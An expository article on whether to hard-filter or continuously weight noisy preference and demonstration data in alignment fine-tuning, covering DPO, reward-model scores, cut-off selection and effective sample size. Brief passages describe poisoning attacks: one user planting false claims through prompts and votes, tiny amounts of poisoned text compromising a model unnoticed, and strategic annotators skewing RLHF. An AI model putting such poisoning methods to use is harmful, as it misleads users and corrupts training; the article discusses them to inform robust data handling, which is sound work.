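# Weighting or Filtering Noisy Data in Alignment Fine-Tuning

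## The choice and the data it applies to

Alignment fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already predict text, using a much smaller set of examples, towards behaviour its developers want, such as following instructions or refusing to help with a crime. Most of the examples come from people. Contractors write good answers, crowd workers compare pairs of answers, users press a thumbs-up button, and some developers also gather web text that resembles the behaviour they want. All of this data contains errors, so developers have to decide how much each example should count.

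The simplest method is a hard filter, which scores every example, keeps those above a cut-off and discards the rest. Instance weighting keeps all the examples but gives the better ones more influence on the model. Advantage weighting comes from offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from a fixed record of past actions and their rewards. It weights a response by how much better it is than expected from the model on that prompt. The mathematics of these approaches is nearly the same, but they treat doubtful examples differently, and fine-tuning data contains a great many of those.

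### How a model learns from responses and comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set a pattern that much of the later work follows. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that the second model rated highly.

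Imitation uses the log-likelihood loss. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying those probabilities along a response gives the probability p of the whole response, and the loss is

loss = −log p(response | prompt)

The loss is high when the model gives the example response a low probability, and training lowers the loss by making that response more likely. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.30, so training changes the model most where the example differs most from the model's predictions. This is also true of bad examples, because the formula applies in the same way to a careful answer and to a piece of spam in the same file.

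Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. Each comparison yields a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which one the annotator preferred. Learning from pairs requires an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

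Here r is the hidden quality of a response, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The wider the gap in quality, the more reliably people pick the better response. They split evenly when there is no gap, pick the better one 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. The model therefore allows only for errors made by people who share a single ranking and slip more often when two responses are close in quality. It does not cover annotators who click at random or rank the responses differently.

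A reward model is a network that learns to estimate r from the pairs. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which falls as the reward of the chosen response rises above that of the rejected one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average reward. A penalty of strength β keeps it from drifting far from the reference model, the frozen model from which fine-tuning starts.

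Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: under that penalty, the best language model gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives β × log(p/p_ref), where p_ref is the probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The two responses of a pair share their prompt, so the extra term cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. The language model can then learn from the pairs directly:

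margin = β × [log(p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected))]

DPO loss = −log σ(margin)

The margin measures how strongly the model being trained favours one response over the other, relative to the reference model. Training shifts it towards the chosen response.

DPO already weights each pair, scaling its gradient by σ(−margin), so the pairs where the model disagrees most with the label get the most weight. Suppose the model rightly favours the better response by a margin of 2. If the label is correct, the pair gets a weight of 0.12. If the label is flipped, meaning it marks the response the annotator would not in fact prefer, the margin becomes −2 and the weight rises to 0.88, about seven times as much. The weighting therefore concentrates training on mislabelled pairs, but a developer cannot simply remove it, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without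 it could make the model degenerate.

### Filtering as a special case of weighting

All of these losses fit into one form:

total loss = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, which presents software for controlling how a model uses its training data, obtain selection from this form by restricting the weights. A hard filter is the case in which every wᵢ is either 0 or 1. Instance weighting allows any wᵢ ≥ 0, so that an example with weight 2 pulls as hard as two copies of it would. Advantage weighting derives wᵢ from

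advantageᵢ = reward of response i − reward expected for its prompt

usually through an exponential, much like the one from which DPO starts.

If six responses have scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.62, 0.58, 0.30 and 0.05, where a score is any number that estimates an example's quality, safety or correctness, a cut-off of 0.6 keeps the top three at full weight and drops the rest. It treats the 0.62 response the same as the 0.95 response but drops the 0.58 response, although few scoring methods are accurate to 0.04. If the developer uses the score as the weight instead, the 0.58 response gets 94% of the weight of the 0.62 response. However, the 0.05 response keeps a small influence, even though it may be outright spam. Uneven weights also lower the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same statistical precision.

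Advantage weighting can even reverse the order. Suppose the scores are rewards, and the 0.80 response answers an easy prompt on which the model averages 0.85, while the 0.58 response answers a hard prompt on which it averages 0.30. The advantages are −0.05 and +0.28, so the response with the lower score gets more weight.

Filtering and weighting share a formula, but Liang and colleagues point out that they differ in how much computation they need. A filter removes examples before they reach the model, so the discarded ones need no further computation. Weighting has to run every example, even those with weights near zero, through the model at least far enough to compute its loss. For six responses of equal length, the filter at 0.6 would roughly halve the computation used in training.

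### Four kinds of noise in human judgments

InstructGPT's contractors had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. We can't tell from this rate whether the disagreements came from accidental errors, careless labeling or differences of opinion, and the right way to treat the data depends on the cause.

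Honest mistakes are the most familiar kind of noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) includes misread instructions and interface faults among the invalid reasons for a label, and notes that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce such errors. Other mistakes happen because the material is hard to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports repeated cases where even trained annotators could not confidently pick the better response in a pair.

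One way to measure honest error is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two chatbot answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on stored personal information. Ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and picked the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then kept only the "much better" judgments for their model, a hard filter that left 291 pairs from the original 972 judgments. Continuous weights would have given the slight preferences a little influence. But the retest included only 29 slight preferences, too few to distinguish 59% agreement from chance, so the filter may have discarded very little useful information.

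Annotators are also poor at catching their own errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) had 50 online participants choose between two AI responses and then justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. This suggests that asking annotators to review their answers will correct few flipped labels, though it does not prove that the original choices were wrong.

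Honest mistakes don't always cancel out either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several that bias labels in one direction: longer answers look more helpful, annotators prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy correct ones, and an annotator's standards drift over time. Adding annotators averages out random errors but does not remove a bias they share.

Careless and spam answers come from people who want the payment without the work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 judgments, about 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Language models have made this kind of cheating easier. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who crowdsource data. Of the 100 who had gathered free-text answers, 44 had noticed responses written by a language model, and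 28 of those 44 named suspiciously fast completion as a sign. The true share of researchers who received such responses is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers reported them more often. Of the 44, 57% had excluded such responses, 27% had kept some with a warning label, and 14% had kept some and treated them as normal. Cheating is even harder to detect when workers only click A or B, because there is no writing style to recognise.

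Saboteurs are rarer and do more damage per label, because their errors all point the same way. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user, using only prompts and up- and downvotes, can plant false claims that the model then repeats to other users. An annotator may also sabotage the data without malice, by overstating a sincere preference to sway the model. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single such annotator can make the result of one recent training method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that any method immune to this tactic must, in the worst case, do at least k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of annotators. These are worst cases under simplified assumptions, so they show what one person could do but give little indication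 of how often it happens.

Genuine disagreement between annotators can look like noise in the data, but it is not error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts variation as noise if it hides the true label and as signal if it comes from people's beliefs and experience. Such disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public preference datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses, and found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples they read by hand, differing preferences about answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, while errors in the responses did so in only 14% and 24%. The original release of one of the datasets had left out the pairs with high disagreement. A developer who trains on such a release is using data that has already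 been through a hard filter, which removed mostly differences of taste.

The border is not sharp, since some answers express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places annotators' responses on a scale from no signal to a stable, genuine preference.

Where the errors fall can matter as much as how many there are. Wenbin Wu trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after swapping some of the labels. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses in the smaller model, and it took 33% to do the same in the larger one. At 10%, the smaller model's accuracy, which developers usually watch, had dropped by less than one percentage point. Wu then fixed the rate at 30% and varied which pairs had their labels swapped. Swaps among the clearest pairs reversed 23% of the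 smaller model's preferences, compared with 40% for swaps among the closest pairs. Honest annotators are least certain about close pairs, so an error rate that looks tolerable can do a lot of harm.

### Text that nobody labelled

Web text adds a fifth problem, which is that nobody has judged it for the purpose at hand. Xu and colleagues contrast such text, which developers gather passively, with data that records human judgments, where one can observe how annotators vary. Ou Wu's survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists factual errors and contradictory statements among the usual defects of web text. It also cites a demonstration that poisoned text amounting to 0.001% of the data can compromise a model while its benchmark results stay normal.

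The score for such text has to come from a classifier or from votes that people cast for their own reasons. A classifier repeats its mistakes on similar texts, and because it gives each text only one score, there is no disagreement between raters to reveal them. A score of 0.58 from a panel of annotators may hide a split between those who liked the text and those who didn't, but the individual ratings would show it. The same score from a classifier may only mean that the text is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

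Votes have the opposite weakness, in that there are too few of them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "love" reactions of people using Meta's chatbot. Users gave that reaction to about 0.1% of messages. Every other message counted as a zero, whether the user disliked it or did not bother to react. Votes on a web forum are ambiguous in the same way, since a post without upvotes may be bad or just unread.

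### Three tests

A developer can judge any treatment of noisy data by which values the model learns, how much bad annotators can influence it, and whether an outsider can reconstruct which data the developer used and how much weight each example got.

As an example involving values, suppose the responses scoring 0.58 and 0.30 are the only two of the six in a regional dialect, and the classifier that produced the scores gives dialect lower scores than it deserves. The filter at 0.6 removes the dialect from training. Using the scores as weights keeps it but reduces its share from a third of the examples to 27% of the total weight, so the classifier's bias still has an effect, though a smaller one than with the filter.

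Which method is safer against a malicious annotator depends on where the annotator's examples score relative to the cut-off. Raising the 0.58 response to 0.61 changes its weight from 0 to 1 under the filter, but adds only 0.03 if the score is used as the weight. If the annotator instead raises the 0.05 response to 0.55, the filter still excludes it, while score weighting gives it eleven times its previous weight.

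To reconstruct a filtered training set, an outsider needs the scores, the cut-off and the full list of candidates. Continuous weighting adds each example's weight and the rule that produced it, and advantage weighting adds the reward model and its estimate of the expected reward for every prompt. Filtering requires the shortest record, but developers can also most easily leave that record incomplete. An auditor who receives only the three surviving responses cannot tell whether the cut-off removed spam or responses written in a dialect.

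## Scoring the examples and setting a cut-off

A hard filter can only be as good as the scores it uses. Developers take these scores from reward models, classifiers, language models acting as judges, user votes, agreement between annotators, the model they are training, or estimates of each example's effect on a validation set. These are all indirect measures of quality, and each is prone to different errors.

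### What each score measures

A reward model predicts human preferences least reliably on material unlike its training comparisons. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used the top-ranked reward model of its size to score a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and kept the 2,000 pairs with the widest gap in reward between the two responses. A model trained on these pairs had a win rate of 82%, compared with 84% for one trained on 2,000 random pairs. A reward model can also be wrong by a wide margin. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the incorrect answer received a reward 6.2 higher than the correct one.

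A toxicity classifier estimates how closely a text resembles text that labellers marked as toxic, and a topic classifier estimates how closely it resembles text on a given subject. Neither measures whether a response is worth imitating. They can flag a refusal because it names a crime and miss instructions for fraud that are politely worded. Some also give worse scores to text written in dialect. Developers still use these classifiers because they take little enough compute to run on millions of web pages.

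A language model acting as judge grades a response against a list of criteria. In UltraFeedback, the dataset behind most of the experiments below, GPT-4 graded four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the usual version, the response with the best grade is the chosen one and a random one of the other three is the rejected one. The grades are coarse. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that about half the pairs differ by less than one point. A judge's biases are also easy to miss if a similar model evaluates the finished system, because both favour the same things.

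User votes measure the reactions of only those users who vote. They are also rare, and they mislead when the counts are small. A post with three upvotes out of three scores 1.0, while one with 80 out of 100 scores 0.80, so a cut-off of 0.9 would keep only the first post, even though less is known about it. A common remedy is to add one imaginary upvote and one imaginary downvote to each post, which changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.79.

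Agreement between annotators measures how clear-cut a judgment is. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they all agree on 52% of pairs, and 98% of those unanimous labels are correct. Annotators who share a liking for long answers do not err independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. Scoring by agreement also gives a low score to every pair on which people sincerely differ. A related method measures conflict between ratings of separate aspects of a response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, got better results from training on the 30% of pairs with the most negative conflict scores than from training on all the data.

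The model's loss or margin measures how well it already predicts an example. The developer has to compute it on examples the model has not trained on, since a model can memorise a wrong label. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split their data in half, trained on one half, measured the DPO loss on the other, and averaged the losses over three rounds. A high loss may mean that the label is flipped, or that it is correct but too subtle for the model. To find out which was more common, they swapped the labels on the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Training on the swapped pairs still lowered performance. Swapping should have helped if most of the labels had been flipped, so most were probably correct, though a sizeable minority could still have been wrong.

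Of these scores, estimated influence comes closest to measuring whether training on an example will improve the model, which is what a developer wants to know. It also takes the most compute, and it depends on a validation set that may itself contain errors.

### How far quality depends on the model

To measure influence exactly, a developer would train the model with and without each example and compare the results, which would take thousands of training runs. The usual shortcut uses gradients. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which the model's parameters must move to change that loss fastest, so two losses with similar gradients tend to fall together:

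influence of a pair ≈ (gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the pair's loss)

The dot product is positive when a training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss, and negative when the step raises it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used this formula to test which pairs help. They trained two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, using 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. After each pass through the data, they sorted the training pairs by influence, divided them into thirds, and continued training on each third separately. With the lowest third, the test loss rose and the average margin on the test pairs fell below zero. The highest third worked well at first, but then the test loss rose while the average margin kept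 growing, which suggests that the model was increasing the margin on a few pairs and reducing it on many others. Only the middle third steadily improved both measures.

Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a truncated influence function, a hard filter that discards examples scoring above one cut-off or below another. They attribute the result to noise in the validation labels, which makes the most extreme scores the least trustworthy. The test set of 300 pairs is small, but the pattern appeared in both models.

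Scoring 5,000 pairs this way took ten hours on the 1-billion-parameter model, so for larger models they used two scores that are faster to compute. One is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation set, and the other is the margin. They kept pairs that fell in the middle range of both scores, which took five minutes instead of ten hours.

The version that uses fewer resources did well on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. After training on the 64% of the roughly 49,000 available pairs that this version selected, the model beat its starting version in 87% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions on which a judge model compares answers. Choosing the same number of pairs by reward model gave 84%, by GPT-4's grades 81%, and at random 76%. Training on all the data gave 78%, and training on only the discarded pairs gave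 61%. On Qwen3-8B, the method reached 72% and the reward model 69%, while GPT-4's grades and random choice did no better than the full data, at 64%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that quality depends on the model as well as the data, because the pairs selected using models from the same family overlapped more than those selected using models from different families. A more direct test would train one model on pairs selected for another. Deng and colleagues came close to this when they used rewards and margins computed with a 3-billion-parameter model to choose 10% of the pairs for larger models from other families. The chosen pairs beat the full data by 6.5 percentage points on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but by only 0.2 points on one with 14 billion.

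The best cut-off seems to depend on the model more than the ranking does. Gao and colleagues found that models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned a set of test pairs in much the same order. But when they trained Qwen models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to difficult, the smallest (3 billion parameters) did best on the easiest 64% of the data, and the largest (14 billion) on the easiest 81%. A developer can therefore reuse another model's ranking with some confidence, but should choose a new cut-off. *Data-DPO* (2026) describes a compromise that combines a score learned for the target model with an outside quality score and a measure of how much variety each example adds.

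### Large margins or small ones

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the pairs whose responses differ most or the ones whose responses are hardest to tell apart.

Deng and colleagues favour pairs with a large gap in quality, because noise makes a model underestimate how much better one response is than another. Suppose the true gap is 2, so that 88% of people pick the better response. If a fifth of the labels then flip at random, only 73% still mark that response as better, and a model that fits those labels will learn a gap of about 1. Noise is less likely to reverse a preference when the gap is large, so keeping such pairs offsets the underestimate.

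They measure the difference in two ways, by an outside reward model and by the margin of a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. Each measurement becomes a probability that the label is correct, and the probabilities combine as

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Values of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.93, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.5, so a pair needs support from both values to score highly. The table shows the percentage win rates of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 pairs chosen by each rule.

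| Pairs kept | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest reward gap | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Margin nearest zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Both scores combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All the data | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Each score alone did worse than random selection on one of the three datasets, while the combination did well on all three. The summary and dialogue datasets use human judgments, so the benefit is not limited to data graded by GPT-4.

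*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. The paper's rationale is that DPO itself gives these pairs more weight than pairs the model already handles well. On four datasets, this selection beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a harder version of the same benchmark. With 805 questions and win rates near 20%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so no single result is convincing, although all four favor the selection.

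The argument also assumes that the labels are right. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so they first select the pairs where the scoring model rates the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. Such pairs gave the worst results in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The choice of scoring model probably explains the conflict. Deng and colleagues' model was trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin meant that a label contradicted the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a model that another project had already aligned, and its negative margins may often reflect only a difference in taste.

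Huang and colleagues resolve part of the dispute by pointing out that "larger" and "smaller" often refer to different quantities. Earlier studies had found it useful to keep pairs with a large reward gap or with a small margin in the model being trained. A pair offers most when both hold, because the reward model then sees a clear difference that the language model has yet to learn. Their score is

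alignment potential = |reward gap| − |margin|

The absolute values guard against errors by the reward model. In the example with the incorrect answer, the reward gap was 6.2, but the language model correctly favoured the other response, with a margin of −5.5. Subtracting the signed margin gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that calculation, which would put a mislabelled pair near the top of the ranking. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below its average of 1.3. Training on the top 40% of pairs by the absolute-value score beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 for a Llama model and by 6.2 points for a Gemma model.

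The meaning of a small margin also depends on when it is measured. Huang and colleagues measured the margin before preference training, when a small value is promising because it shows that the model still has something to learn from the example. (The DPO margin is zero at that stage, so they compared the average log-probability per token of the two responses instead.) Deng and colleagues measured it after training on a sample, when a small value is suspicious because the label may not fit the pattern of the others.

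Both sides may also overestimate how much the difference between responses matters. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap separately, using a reward model to measure both. Better chosen responses, with the gap held about constant, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected response added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pairs with a large reward gap tend to contain a good chosen response, which may be largely why selecting them works. A filter based only on the gap will keep a mediocre chosen response if the rejected one is terrible, so it makes sense to score the chosen response on its own too.

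### Hard pairs and the choice of loss

A pair that is useless for comparison can still contain a good answer to imitate. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty by the difference between the two grades, and trained a Llama model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The results got worse as the pairs got harder. One explanation is that DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3, the margin grows and the loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to give the good answer. The risk is greater when the two responses are nearly alike.

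MixDPO trains on the easy pairs with DPO, then on the chosen responses of the hard pairs with the ordinary log-likelihood loss, which can only raise the probability of those responses. With the cut-off at a difference of 0.5, 7,387 pairs counted as hard. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4% with MixDPO. Stopping after the easy pairs gave a lower adjusted win rate, so training on the hard pairs helped on this benchmark. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below plain DPO's 20.4%.

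This fits with Pan and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit comes from the chosen response. In one of their experiments, training the model to imitate the best responses gave a win rate of 35.8%, and DPO with the same chosen responses and newly generated rejected ones gave 37.6%.

MixDPO is very sensitive to the cut-off. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.0, the adjusted win rate fell to 6.5%. At 1.5, where about half the pairs counted as hard, the rate was 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training. Sending more pairs to imitation also leaves fewer for DPO, so the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

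Dropping the hard pairs instead is risky. Gao and colleagues reported that discarding high-loss pairs raised win rates by 9 to 16 points over plain DPO. But when Pang and colleagues tried that method on a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions, it reached 3.3%, against 19.5% for plain DPO. This gap suggests that the setup matters at least as much as the filtering principle, and that developers should test a published filter on their own model before relying on it.

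### Choosing the cut-off

Many researchers choose a cut-off by training at several settings and comparing benchmark results. This is expensive, and it makes the method look better than it is if the final result comes from the same benchmark. Gao and colleagues, for instance, chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after looking at results on the same 805 questions they later used for their main comparison. Labelling a sample by hand is cheaper and shows what the filter removes.

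The developer first draws a random sample from the whole dataset and has careful people mark each example as good or bad without seeing its score. The developer then uses these labels to estimate the filter's precision and recall at each possible cut-off. Precision is the share of removed examples that are bad, and recall is the share of all bad examples that the filter removes. A stricter cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision.

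The labelled sample has to be large enough to contain plenty of bad examples. If 10% of the data is bad, 500 labels will include only about 50 bad examples, and a measured recall of 90% could easily be off by eight points in either direction. Labelling extra low-scoring examples helps, as long as the developer gives each one less weight so that the totals still represent the whole dataset.

Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 examples are bad. At a lenient cut-off, a classifier removes 70% of the bad examples and 2% of the good ones. At a strict cut-off, it removes 90% of the bad examples and 15% of the good ones.

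| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples removed | 700 | 900 |
| Good examples lost | 180 | 1,350 |
| Good examples lost per bad one removed | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |
| Bad examples among those kept | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The average of 1.5 good examples lost per bad one removed makes the strict cut-off look better than it is. Moving from lenient to strict removes another 200 bad examples but also another 1,170 good ones, or nearly six for each bad one. That is worthwhile only if keeping a bad example does about six times as much harm as losing a good one. Someone removing clumsy answers from a set of cooking questions would probably stay with the lenient cut-off, but the strict one is worth using if the bad examples explain how to make a weapon.

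The number of good examples lost for each bad one removed also depends on how much of the data is bad. If only 100 of the 10,000 examples were bad, the strict cut-off would remove 90 of them along with 1,485 good ones, or 16.5 good examples for each bad one. A cut-off that worked on one dataset can therefore remove too many good examples from a cleaner one, even if the classifier is equally accurate on both.

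Before applying the filter, the developer should read examples from just above and just below the cut-off, and some from far below it. Those near the cut-off should look about equally good. If the ones just below it are mostly of one kind, such as short answers or answers about medicine, the score is probably measuring that feature instead of quality. Those far below should be plainly bad, and any good ones among them indicate a fault in the scorer that moving the cut-off will not fix.

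### Examples near the line

Even with a well-chosen cut-off, whether an example close to it is kept depends largely on chance. If the earlier scores of 0.62 and 0.58 are the two responses' true scores, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a cut-off at 0.6 keeps the better response 58% of the time and the worse one 42%. This matters most when many examples lie near the cut-off, as in UltraFeedback, where the differences between grades are small.

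Defenders of hard filters can reply that the lowest-scoring examples matter more than those in the middle. When scores serve as weights, each piece of spam keeps a small influence, and these add up. A thousand pieces with a score of 0.05 count for as much as 50 perfect answers, whereas a filter removes them entirely.

Filtering also requires only that the scores rank the examples correctly. If a scorer reported the square of every score, the developer could square the cut-off and keep the same examples. If the scores were used as weights, squaring them would raise the ratio between the weights of responses scoring 0.62 and 0.05 from about 12 to about 154. This is an advantage for filtering because the sizes of the scores from reward models and judges rarely have a precise meaning.

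A strict requirement, or hard gate, can also help when each example has several scores, because in a sum a high value on one score can make up for a failure on another. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compares DPO training on 4,000 pairs built with a hard gate and on 4,000 built from a plain sum of two scores. The model trained on the gated pairs met its target in 31% of attempts, compared with 13% for the model trained on the summed pairs. The two models did equally well on a set of school mathematics problems, where both rules produced nearly the same training signal.

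All these advantages depend on the scorer rating the bad examples below the cut-off. In the worked case, the lenient filter keeps 300 of them, and each has the same weight as the best answer in the dataset.

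## Giving each example a continuous weight

Continuous weights let a developer reduce the influence of doubtful examples without discarding them. The function that turns scores into weights determines the size of the reduction, and a steep function can waste nearly as much data as a filter.

### Turning scores into weights

The simplest rule uses the score itself as the weight. This makes sense only if the scores have a meaningful zero, so that a response scoring 0.8 deserves twice the influence of one scoring 0.4. Rewards have no meaningful zero, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged but make proportional weights nearly equal. Negative rewards would also produce negative weights.

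An exponential, which advantage weighting also uses, avoids both problems:

weight = exp(score/β)

Adding a constant to every score now multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The parameter β sets how steeply the weights rise with the score. The six responses scored earlier range from 0.95 down to 0.05. The top one gets 2.5 times the weight of the bottom one when β is 1, 37 times when β is 0.25, and about 8,100 times when β is 0.1.

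A density ratio corrects the mixture of the data instead of judging single examples:

weight = frequency in the target data / frequency in the available data

If a collection is 90% casual chat and 10% medical questions, a developer who wants equal shares gives each chat example a weight of 0.56 and each medical example a weight of 5. For free text, the developer can train a classifier to tell target text from available text, using equal amounts of both. If the classifier gives a text a probability c of coming from the target, its weight is the ratio c/(1 − c). A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and one of 0.999 gives 999, so a tiny error in c can change a weight tenfold. Weighting by this ratio can also partly correct a dataset that a filter has skewed.

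Developers can also learn the weights from a small validation set that they trust. This uses the same dot product as influence scores. A training step on weighted examples lowers the validation loss by roughly

learning rate × Σ wᵢ × (gradient of the validation loss · gradient of lossᵢ)

so the method raises the weights of examples with a positive dot product, lowers the others, and repeats the calculation as the model changes.

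Researchers also weight examples by the model's own loss, but they disagree about whether high-loss examples should get more weight or less. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives more weight to examples that the model already predicts well, to preserve the model's earlier abilities. Other methods give more weight to high-loss examples, because the model has more to learn from them. This is riskier with noisy data, since flipped labels also produce high losses.

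### How much data the weights leave

Uneven weights make the average gradient noisier. Suppose the gradients of different examples vary independently, each with variance V. The plain average of n gradients has variance V/n, and the weighted average has variance V × Σw²/(Σw)². Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw²

*FOSSIL* (2025), which proposes a weighting method for small and unbalanced datasets, links this formula to a correction that Leslie Kish described for survey sampling in 1965. If the six scores are used directly as weights, they sum to 3.30 and their squares sum to 2.36, so the effective sample size is 3.30²/2.36, or about 4.6. The table compares this with other weighting rules.

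| Rule | Weight on the 0.95 response | Weight on the 0.58 response | Weight on the 0.05 response | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.6 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Score as weight | 29% | 18% | 1.5% | 4.6 |
| exp(s/1) | 24% | 16% | 10% | 5.6 |
| exp(s/0.25) | 47% | 11% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| exp(s/0.1) | 78% | 2% | 0.01% | 1.6 |

With β at 0.25, the developer keeps all six responses but gets the precision of about three, hardly better than with the filter. The response that may be spam still has 1.3% of the weight, and nearly half of the total weight goes to one response, whose score may be wrong. With β at 0.1, the weighting discards more information than the filter does.

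Effective sample size is most useful for detecting when a few examples have most of the weight. A high value is not a goal in itself, because equal weights give the maximum of 6 even though they give the spam full weight.

Density ratios are especially prone to this in language models. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning on responses from an older copy of the model, points out that a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 200 tokens is 2% more likely under the target, the response gets a weight of 52.

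*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked such weights while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At step 11, the effective sample size fell below half the batch, and the deviation that the weights were meant to control began to rise. By step 30, the deviation was 152 times its starting level.

Effective sample size can also expose a mistake in the weighting rule. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the weight of an unfinished response fell with every token, so responses that stopped early gained weight regardless of quality. In a test where the weights should not have favored any length, the effective sample size was only 8% of the set, and the weighted average length was 26 tokens below the unweighted average. The loss curve would not have revealed the problem. Correcting for length raised the effective sample size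 to 99.7%.

### Using weights in training

Developers usually rescale the weights so that they average about 1, since doubling every weight would otherwise double the gradient. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) rescales the weights within each batch, which kept their average between 0.98 and 1.04 throughout training.

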